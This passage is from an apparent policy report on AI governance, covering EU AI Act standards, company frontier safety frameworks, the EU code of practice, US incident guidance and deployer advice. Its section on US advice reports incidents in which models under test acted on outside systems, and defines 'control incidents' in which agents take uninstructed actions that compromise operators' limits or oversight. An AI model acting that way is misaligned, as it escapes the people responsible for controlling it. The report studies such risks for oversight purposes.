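EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives 12 July 2026 as the date of adoption. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable under the Act on 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering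 site Ingenieros.es.

The process took about three years and five months from the first request, compared with the 2024 average of 6.1 years for harmonised standards. The Commission cited the standard only about three months after its adoption. Most of the delay was in the drafting. The other standards are further behind.

The table groups the ten subjects in the Commission's request by the document that covers them. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. "Draft" in the last column means CEN and CENELEC had not published the standard by the end of July 2026.

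| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft for enquiry, May 2026 |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
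| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Adopted July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | AI conformity assessment framework | Draft |

The drafts also depend on one another. Parts of prEN 18229-1 count as requirements of prEN 18228, so a company can't fully apply the risk management standard until JTC 21 has finished the one on logging and oversight.

### What EN 18286 requires

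Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system and lists 13 things it must include. The provider needs written procedures for designing and testing the AI system and for managing its data. It also has to monitor the AI system after sale, report serious incidents to the authorities and set out which managers are responsible for what. EN 18286 turns this list into requirements that apply in any sector.

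EN 18286 mainly supports one article of the Act, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its importance when it says "This standard changes everything". ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work and helped to write EN 18286, is more measured. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it welcomes the translation of legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. Those processes touch on risk, oversight, data and cybersecurity, but the detailed standards on each of these subjects are still to come.

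The EU prefers to use international standards where it can, and the Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in how the two define risk and in what the management systems are for, so a company's existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is unlikely to be enough to meet the article.

ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A software company could therefore list a late product launch as a risk under ISO/IEC 42001, but the launch is irrelevant to the Act unless it harms somebody. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own aims for AI responsibly, while the quality system required by Article 17 of the Act is meant to keep products within the law. A company can also choose which activities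 its ISO certificate covers, but its quality system under the Act has to cover every high-risk AI system it provides.

The gap is narrower than the Commission's wording suggests, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society. Companies certified to it can probably reuse much of their paperwork. EN 18286 must also be a process standard, because Article 17 regulates the company. The drafts on accuracy, bias and risk matter more for product quality.

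### The draft on risk management

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, adapts a method from product safety. Some of its vocabulary comes from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights but excludes risks to the organisation itself.

The earlier example of CV-screening software also illustrates the method, this time from the supplier's side. The supplier first writes down the software's intended purpose and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening their CVs.

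The supplier then looks for hazards, which are possible sources of harm. One hazard is that the model was trained on records from firms that had mostly hired men. A hazardous situation arises when a qualified woman applies to an employer that relies on the model's scores. The harm is that she loses a fair chance at the job.

The next step is to estimate the risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it is. In the trial, the software shortlisted 45% of men and 30% of women. If the two groups were equally qualified, 15 in every 100 women missed out on a place on the shortlist that they would have had at the men's rate. Severity is harder to judge because it depends on the applicant. Missing one interview hardly matters to someone with three other offers, but may matter a great deal to someone who has been out of work for a year.

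The supplier compares this estimate with its risk acceptability criteria. Suppose those criteria allow a gap of at most 5 percentage points. The software's gap is larger, so the supplier has to control the risk in the order the Act sets. It must first reduce the risk through better design as far as is technically feasible, here perhaps by retraining the model on more balanced data. It then adds safeguards, such as sending borderline rejections to a recruiter. It also gives employers the information and training they need. A warning in the manual would not be enough if retraining could have fixed the problem.

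Suppose that, after retraining, the software shortlists 40% of women and still 45% of men. The remaining 5-point gap is the residual risk, and it is just within the supplier's limit. The supplier must also consider the overall residual risk from all hazards, because a small disadvantage for women, another for older applicants and a form that blind applicants struggle to use may add up to an unacceptable risk. The supplier records all of this in a risk management file and has to keep it up to date as information comes in from customers.

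### Who decides what risk is acceptable

In this example, the result depends on the 5-point limit, which the company chose for itself, as it would under the NIST and ISO documents. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The medical device standard contains almost identical wording, again mainly because no single figure suits every product. prEN 18228 has to cover uses as different as marking exams and checking travellers at a border. What counts as good performance also changes as the technology improves.

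A common figure is even harder to agree on when fundamental rights are involved. An informative annex to the draft, which providers do not have to follow, discusses how the protection of rights varies and how to set criteria for interfering with them. Setting a figure is also politically difficult. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that standards bodies have wider discretion when their work concerns fundamental rights. If JTC 21 specified an acceptable rate of wrongful rejection, a private committee would be deciding for the whole EU how much unfairness people must accept.

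The provider's freedom has limits. It must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft explains as what people in the field currently accept as good practice. Other standards or laws can require specific methods for particular systems, and discrimination law applies whatever criteria the provider has set. But where a field has no accepted practice yet, the state of the art gives an inspector little to judge a system against. Makers of medical devices can compare their products with years of clinical experience, and for riskier devices an outside body checks their work before sale.

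For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment. The provider therefore sets the limit and also confirms that its software meets it. A national authority can later ask for the provider's file and challenge the limit, and a court can overrule either of them. If the Commission cites prEN 18228 in its present form, such a challenge will be harder, because the provider may have followed a harmonised standard correctly and still chosen a lenient limit.

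This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission could ask for firmer rules on how providers justify their limits, or accept that a general standard can't do more. Until it has reviewed the final text, nobody can be sure how much the standard will protect providers or the public.

### How the deadlines moved

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending law that postponed them. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to an October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act "will take full effect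 in 2028".

The late standards were an official reason for the change. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), "the delayed preparation of standards" made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The preamble gives equal weight to the delay in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, so finishing the standards on time might not have been enough to keep the original dates.

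Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when harmonised standards are late or inadequate. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it was not planning to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

The Commission originally proposed to make the new dates depend on whether standards and other support were available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. These let companies plan and prevent a slow committee from delaying the law indefinitely, but the duties could again fall due before the standards are ready.

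The timetable for risk management looks tight. EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If prEN 18228 takes as long, the Commission will cite it around the middle of 2027, leaving providers about six months before the December deadline. Job applicants have to wait 16 months longer than originally planned for the protections the Act gives them.

### Who writes the standards

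Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that large companies have too much say in this work. It counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 came from consultancies, together 55% (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of these 78 represented US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society had 9% of the seats.

The Commission answers with different figures, from a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent out in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. The figures may differ partly because of how each survey classified people, since a self-employed consultant could count as "independent" in one and as industry in the other. The questionnaire also covers only the experts who answered it.

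Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the affiliations made public and wants consultants to name the clients they represent. The Commission has no official statistics.

The Commission also defends industry's role, arguing that turning law into technical specifications takes people who know how to build AI, and that companies will be the main users of the resulting standards. The point about expertise is fair, but the people who know most about the technology also have an interest in requirements that their own products already meet.

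Groups representing small firms, workers and consumers provide some counterweight. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, the consumer group, has experts in every working group. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) pointed out that far more organisations concerned with fundamental rights were taking part than in other product safety work. The EU gives the four officially recognised groups for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI.

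National bodies, not companies, vote on the finished drafts, which limits any one firm's influence. But the experts who attend every meeting shape the drafts, and attending takes time and money. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part remain obstacles for these groups. The October 2025 decision may have made the imbalance worse, because it gave six drafts to a small group of people who were already active.

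### Who can read them

Standards bodies sell their documents, and the income helps pay for their work. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as a PDF "for immediate download after purchase". The obvious objection is that people should not have to pay to read a text that helps determine whether a company has obeyed the law.

The EU's Court of Justice has partly accepted that objection. In 2016 it held in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Public.Resource.Org, which campaigns for free access to legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know built on that ruling by asking the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because citizens must be able to see the law that applies to them.

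By that reasoning, anyone should now be able to ask the Commission for a copy of EN 18286. But the ruling did not require CEN and CENELEC to publish their standards online for free or stop selling them, so many small firms will presumably keep paying for them.

The Commission takes the view that the Malamud ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard has no legal effect and is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it. It says it must refuse requests for these documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This is a plausible reading of the judgment, but it gives people the right to read a standard only after the chance to change it has passed. The public enquiry partly addresses this concern, since anyone may comment on a draft at that stage. By then, though, the experts have already made most of the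 choices, and the public can't see who argued for what.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 and asked the Commission to apply rules on conflicts of interest, membership and transparency similar to those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a good argument against excluding providers, but a much weaker one against asking participants to disclose whom they work for. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

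The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first, and in a letter of 30 April she called for a meeting to explore whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). Her decision of 25 November was milder than the campaigners had hoped. She found no maladministration, and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve more of civil society (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Her office published the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, let alone CEN and CENELEC,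 which are private organisations.

Legislators could go further by requiring standards bodies to disclose who their experts work for. In early October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law that governs European standards, and Parliament and the member states could include this requirement while they negotiate the text. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. SMEUnited, which represents small businesses, objected in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the plan could reduce small firms' part in standards work to supporting EU legislation.

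## The case for provisional rules for the most capable models

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 with no harmonised standard to support them, although the EU postponed its duties for hiring software and other high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, work instead from company policies, a European code of practice and US government advice, all written with the expectation that they will be revised.

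### Why supporters want something in writing now

Harmonised standards take years to write, while a company can change its own policy in weeks. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so by the time a committee finished a standard for one model, the developer would have replaced that model many times, and the main dangers might have changed.

Supporters also think people can agree on what to do about a danger before they agree on when it will arrive. Researchers disagree about how soon a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but most would accept that such a model needs stronger safeguards than one without that ability. If a company writes the rule early, it doesn't have to consider which safeguards are needed for the first time in the week of a product launch.

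Many leading developers hold this view, at least officially. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to publish policies of this kind, and California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have one. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, oversaw the drafting of the code of practice, and the AI Act requires it to encourage revisions as standards emerge. Three US agencies took a similar approach in October 2026 when they issued advice on incidents during training and testing. These supporters disagree about whether the rules should be compulsory, since the American advice is voluntary and the European code is backed by law.

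### What a company framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches given levels of capability. It normally covers only very large harms. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Bad medical advice given by a chatbot to one person would fall outside the framework, although it might break other company rules.

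For each risk, the company sets one or more capability thresholds. A threshold describes what a model can do, which is easier to test than how much harm it will cause. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. Companies can't test this by letting amateurs make weapons, so they use substitutes such as exam questions and simulated planning exercises. The results are often unclear, and companies sometimes treat a model as having reached a threshold because they can't rule it out.

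The framework then sets safeguards for each threshold. Some limit what users can do with the model, and others protect it from theft, since a thief could remove those limits. Finally, the framework specifies who judges whether the safeguards are good enough, who can stop a release, and who hears about it afterwards.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

The three companies revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version.

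| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, February 2026 | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 |
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (exploratory) |
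| Safeguards | Separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry | At "High", before release; at "Critical", during development as well | Security and release measures for each "critical capability level" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | Google's internal governance bodies |

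All three companies set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, and all three keep the final decision inside the company. They also agree that their promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the decision. Google DeepMind notes that its measures protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

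Anthropic has changed its position the most on this point. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's capabilities. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a much narrower one. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. In return, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety work. The argument has some force, but Anthropic kept the original commitment only while doing so was relatively easy, and it is hard for others to plan around a rule that changes when it becomes difficult to follow.

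The companies differ most visibly on cyberattacks, for which OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds and Anthropic's version 3.0 has no formal one. But in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model posed serious hacking risks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, credits that announcement with starting the White House's work on frontier models. A company's list of thresholds therefore doesn't show every danger it will act on.

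OpenAI's framework has had the hardest test so far. In August 2026 the company announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It later released Astra, the first model to reach its highest cybersecurity threshold. The release did not necessarily breach the framework, which allowed work to continue once the safeguards existed, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were adequate. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. A company can give the work to other staff, but the report shows that a published framework guarantees little about the people who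 apply it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The method came from older industries, and Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced them too.

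According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but follow the method less closely. In aviation, engineers build the safety argument from the start of design and maintain it until the aircraft is retired. They can say that an engine is safe because of decisions they made while developing it, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. The AI literature mostly concerns the decision to release a finished model, and the argument tends to be that testers found nothing dangerous. One published template goes straight from the evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without the reasoning that should connect them.

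Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider hazards earlier, for instance when they choose training methods. This is sensible advice, but while engineers know why a turbine blade holds, AI developers often can't trace a model's behaviour to a design decision, so they have to rely more on tests. A safety case can at least make that reliance clear. Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when a company writes a safety case only to justify a decision it has already made.

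### What the Frontier Model Forum has published

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its publications are the closest the companies have to a shared account of their practice.

In November 2024 the forum described the common parts of a safety framework: identifying risks and thresholds, evaluating models, reducing risk, and governance. Technical reports in 2025 gave more detail on thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and assessments by outsiders. They explain the options and the reasons for choosing among them, but they do not set a common threshold that would oblige two companies to reach the same decision about the same model.

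Members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of government workshop slides that covers the forum's arrangements, distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and takes place among developers, researchers and governments, while reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. A company could therefore warn its competitors about a weakness promptly without telling any regulator.

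Agreement within the forum is weaker evidence of a settled practice than its members' size suggests. The members compete with one another, so their agreement is some evidence, but they face the same commercial pressures and hire from the same small group of researchers. Independent support would have to come from people who neither build nor sell frontier models.

### The European code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which contains ten commitments, is only for providers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

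| Commitment | What the provider agrees to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and security framework | Write a framework, apply it and keep it up to date |
| 2. Risk identification | Identify the systemic risks of each model |
| 3. Risk analysis | Gather evidence, test the model and estimate each risk |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Set criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to proceed |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Make the model's behaviour and use safer |
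| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model from theft and tampering |
| 7. Model reports | Explain the assessment and safeguards to the AI Office |
| 8. Responsibility | Decide who manages risk, and give them resources |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track incidents and report them to the authorities |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records and publish summaries where necessary |

Much of this resembles a company framework with a regulator added. Anthropic and OpenAI could each reuse large parts of their existing policies for the first seven commitments. The code requires every provider to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main categories in April 2025, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, but both companies have signed the code and so must assess manipulation for the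 AI Office.

Under Commitment 4, the provider chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it would under the draft European standard on risk management. But the code requires it to define measurable levels of risk, explain why they are appropriate and allow a margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed as planned, but it could restrict the model, delay its release or withdraw it. Two providers could still choose different criteria, but each would have to justify its choice to the same office.

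### Who signed and what signing does

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others were small firms whose models fall well below the threshold for the safety chapter, so fewer than 26 took on its ten commitments. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

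Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. It can also affect penalties, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, a company that signs and then ignores its commitments gains little protection.

The AI Office could not impose penalties under these rules for the first year. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the code, which was written in the expectation that it would change, a practical reference for decisions that could cost a large company billions.

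### What Commitment 8 leaves open

Commitment 8 looks like one of the easier parts of the code. A provider must divide up four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, owning and managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Large banks have allocated similar roles for years. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

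Even so, on 28 October 2026 the Commission's publications office released a whole report on the commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) covers how companies should interpret the commitment and what they should do first. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, "because the need for clarification is greatest here".

Suppose a developer has 60 employees, and its head of research is responsible for the risks of a new model because she decides how to train it. The code treats the monitoring role as properly filled if the executive who holds it does not also run a core business area such as research or product development. A firm of this size may have only three executives, all of whom run such areas. The code also lets providers adapt the arrangement to their structure and complexity, but it is not obvious from the text whether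 this allows the head of research to monitor herself or whether the firm must hire someone.

The report interprets the commitment using the ordinary methods of EU law, which consider its wording, the surrounding rules and its purpose. It also considers proportionality, which discourages demands that go further than necessary, and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. These two principles could easily conflict for the small developer. Demanding a full audit department would be disproportionate, but monitoring has little effect if the person doing it is checking her own decisions.

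To make the commitment usable, the European Commission adds comparisons with other safety-critical industries, a list of priorities and a detailed checklist. All laws need some interpretation, so the report is not a sign that the code has failed. Its timing is more awkward, because it came out more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after enforcement began, when signatories should already have written their allocation of responsibilities into their frameworks. Deciding who does what is much easier than deciding how much risk is acceptable, so Commitment 4 will probably take longer to clarify.

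### American advice on incidents

The US has no equivalent of the European code, but in 2026 its agencies began to write down what developers should do when a model acts outside its instructions. Much of the groundwork came from NIST's workshop in May. Raunak and Cihon's slides, *AI Incident Management* (2026), trace the project to the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for including AI in the government's existing incident response plans.

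NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621, came out in November. It covers both attacks on AI systems and harm that the systems cause through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Companies often handle the two separately. The report records participants' views on current practice and gaps in preparedness, so it does not set requirements. For future work, NIST lists monitoring, evidence collection, and new resources to help model developers prepare.

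Some of those resources had already appeared by then. In October, after several incidents in which models under test had acted on outside systems, NIST (through CAISSI), the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that use such agents.

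It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** technical controls; readiness of the organisation and its staff
- **Detect:** monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors
- **Respond:** collecting and analysing evidence; stopping the activity
- **Recover:** confirming containment before work resumes
- **Report:** coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; sharing information publicly

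The agencies also define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the event does not count, because the agent was following the attacker's instructions. A shared definition is useful even before companies agree on remedies, because without one, one laboratory might report a hundred incidents and another none after very similar events.

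The document is openly provisional. It is labelled version 1.0 and predicts that "new technical solutions will continue to reshape the details of implementation". It leaves at least two subjects for future work: a way of scoring severity and the use of AI systems to test the security of critical systems. The lack of a severity scale matters because some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. For now, the agencies ask each organisation to set its own scoring, so companies may disagree about which events are serious enough to report.

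It is also unclear whether developers have to report incidents, and what would happen if they didn't. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new task force on AI said developers must disclose incidents immediately. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day the three agencies published their practices, which make notifying the government voluntary.

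### The White House testing framework

The White House has also arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release, but it has not published the rules. President Trump ordered the work on 2 June 2026. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to produce a voluntary framework for developers in that time.

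Officials met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that government access could begin up to 30 days before a model's release. The order made the capability threshold classified but not the framework, which the White House chose to keep private.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, people briefed on the framework said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September added that the final version has no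 process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. Companies had seen the text at a meeting but could not photograph it, and some were working from memory.

CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that this was still the case on 13 October, and there has been no sign of a public version since.

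The government has good reason to keep its cyber tests secret, since a published description could help developers train models to pass them or show attackers what to look for. The same reason may apply to the threshold, but it doesn't justify withholding the rules on who may see a model, how long a review lasts, or what happens when a company and the government disagree.

The Center for American Progress goes further and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". It points out that in June the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. Companies that saw this have an obvious reason to agree to a review when invited, though one use of export controls does not amount to a licensing system. Because the companies can't show anyone the rules, outsiders can't tell whether a delayed release results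 from the framework or from political pressure.

### Companies writing their own rules

Critics of this approach see a conflict of interest. A frontier developer chooses the dangers it will test for, sets the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. If a rule becomes expensive, the company can publish a new version. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even the government's framework went to three of the largest laboratories for comment, while smaller competitors complained about rules they weren't allowed to see. Large companies might favour requirements that start-ups can't afford.

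Developers' knowledge of their own models explains why they should contribute to the rules, but it is a poor reason to let them decide the final version. The usual defence of having developers write the first draft is that nobody else knows enough to do it. Outsiders have little idea what a model can do until its developer has built it, and a regulator that waited for independent expertise might wait for years.

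A better defence is that publishing rules makes it harder for a company to depart from them unnoticed. Because the earlier rules were public, people could criticise Anthropic for abandoning its promise to pause and compare OpenAI's treatment of Astra with a rule from the previous year. Embarrassment is a weak penalty and did not prevent either decision, but regulators can also turn these documents into firmer duties.

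The European code is the best example. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, more than 1,000 participants contributed, and companies did not get a veto. The code started from company practice and added risks that some companies had left out. Companies still choose their criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify those criteria to an office that can fine them.

The same defence is weaker in the United States. CAISSI could in principle provide an independent view of companies' tests, but its staff now informally report to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This raises doubts about its independence from politicians, if not from companies. Neither the public nor most developers can read the testing framework, so it also lacks the main advantage of a written rule.

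## What the guidance says to organisations and people who use AI

Most organisations that use AI buy it from someone else. There is some general advice for these deployers, but much less than for developers. As a rough measure, the AI Act has fifteen articles on what providers of high-risk systems must do and two on what deployers must do, plus a few duties that both share. All ten subjects in the Commission's request for standards concern the provider's side, so no harmonised standard for deployers is planned.

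Much of the advice for deployers is also in documents written mainly for developers. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many frameworks do not name an audience and that the rest usually describe theirs in general terms. A hospital manager using the NIST framework has to work out which of its 72 subcategories make sense for someone who has never seen the model's training data.

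### CSET's guide to the guidance

Deployers have plenty of guidance to choose from. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) merged 7,741 recommendations from 52 earlier documents into a single framework of 258, an average of about 30 original recommendations for each merged one.

The second stage of the project dealt with how to carry out the recommendations. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) split each recommendation into pairs of an action and its object, such as "develop strategy", and grouped the resulting 814 pairs into 232 practical steps. They then collected more than 1,200 papers, reports and other resources to explain how to take those steps.

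The guide sorts the steps by stage of adoption, by level of the organisation and by team, so a personnel manager can go straight to the entries on the workforce. But it lists 19 teams, each with its own chief officer, and a dental practice with eight staff has none of them. The researchers acknowledge that organisations vary and that their steps will not suit every use. They plan to tailor the advice to particular uses in a third stage.

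Crichton and colleagues also found that the source documents overlap and sometimes conflict. A company without time to read 52 documents probably doesn't have time to resolve their contradictions either, so a merged list is useful even if it adds no new advice. But the list doesn't tell the dental practice which dozen steps would do the most good, which would require evidence on the results of each step.

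### Eight recurring steps

Most advice for deployers comes down to eight steps. The table gives one current document for each and shows where others differ.

| Step | Where it appears | Where the documents differ |
|---|---|---|
| List the AI systems in use | NIST AI RMF, Govern 1.6 | The AI Act requires only public bodies to register the high-risk systems they use |
| Decide which uses to allow | Crichton and colleagues, under "Define" | The AI Act bans some uses outright; NIST leaves the choice to the organisation |
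| Check the supplier | ISO/IEC 42001, B.10.3 | The AI Act tells deployers to follow the supplier's instructions, not to audit the supplier |
| Test in the real setting | NIST AI RMF, Measure 2.3 | The AI Act requires monitoring during use but no trial beforehand |
| Assign a person to oversee | AI Act, Article 26 | NIST asks for defined roles and leaves the overseer's authority to the organisation |
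| Keep logs | AI Act, Article 26: at least six months | NIST sets no period |
| Report problems | AI Act, Article 26: to the supplier and the authorities | NIST also wants affected communities to hear about incidents |
| Stop use when needed | NIST AI RMF, Manage 2.4 | NIST relies on the organisation's own risk tolerance; the AI Act refers to risks to health, safety and rights |

The disagreement about testing probably matters most. NIST recommends that organisations test for bias, but an employer can't check whether software treats disabled applicants fairly without knowing which applicants are disabled, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. In July 2026 the European Union relaxed this restriction for deployers. They may now use sensitive data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, provided they protect the data and delete it afterwards. The same article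 states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so an employer in Europe may run the test NIST recommends but doesn't have to.

Advice on logging conflicts with advice on privacy. Crichton and colleagues list both logging and "data minimization", or keeping as little personal data as possible. A company that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum follows the privacy advice, but an applicant who complains in the eighth month may find that the evidence is gone.

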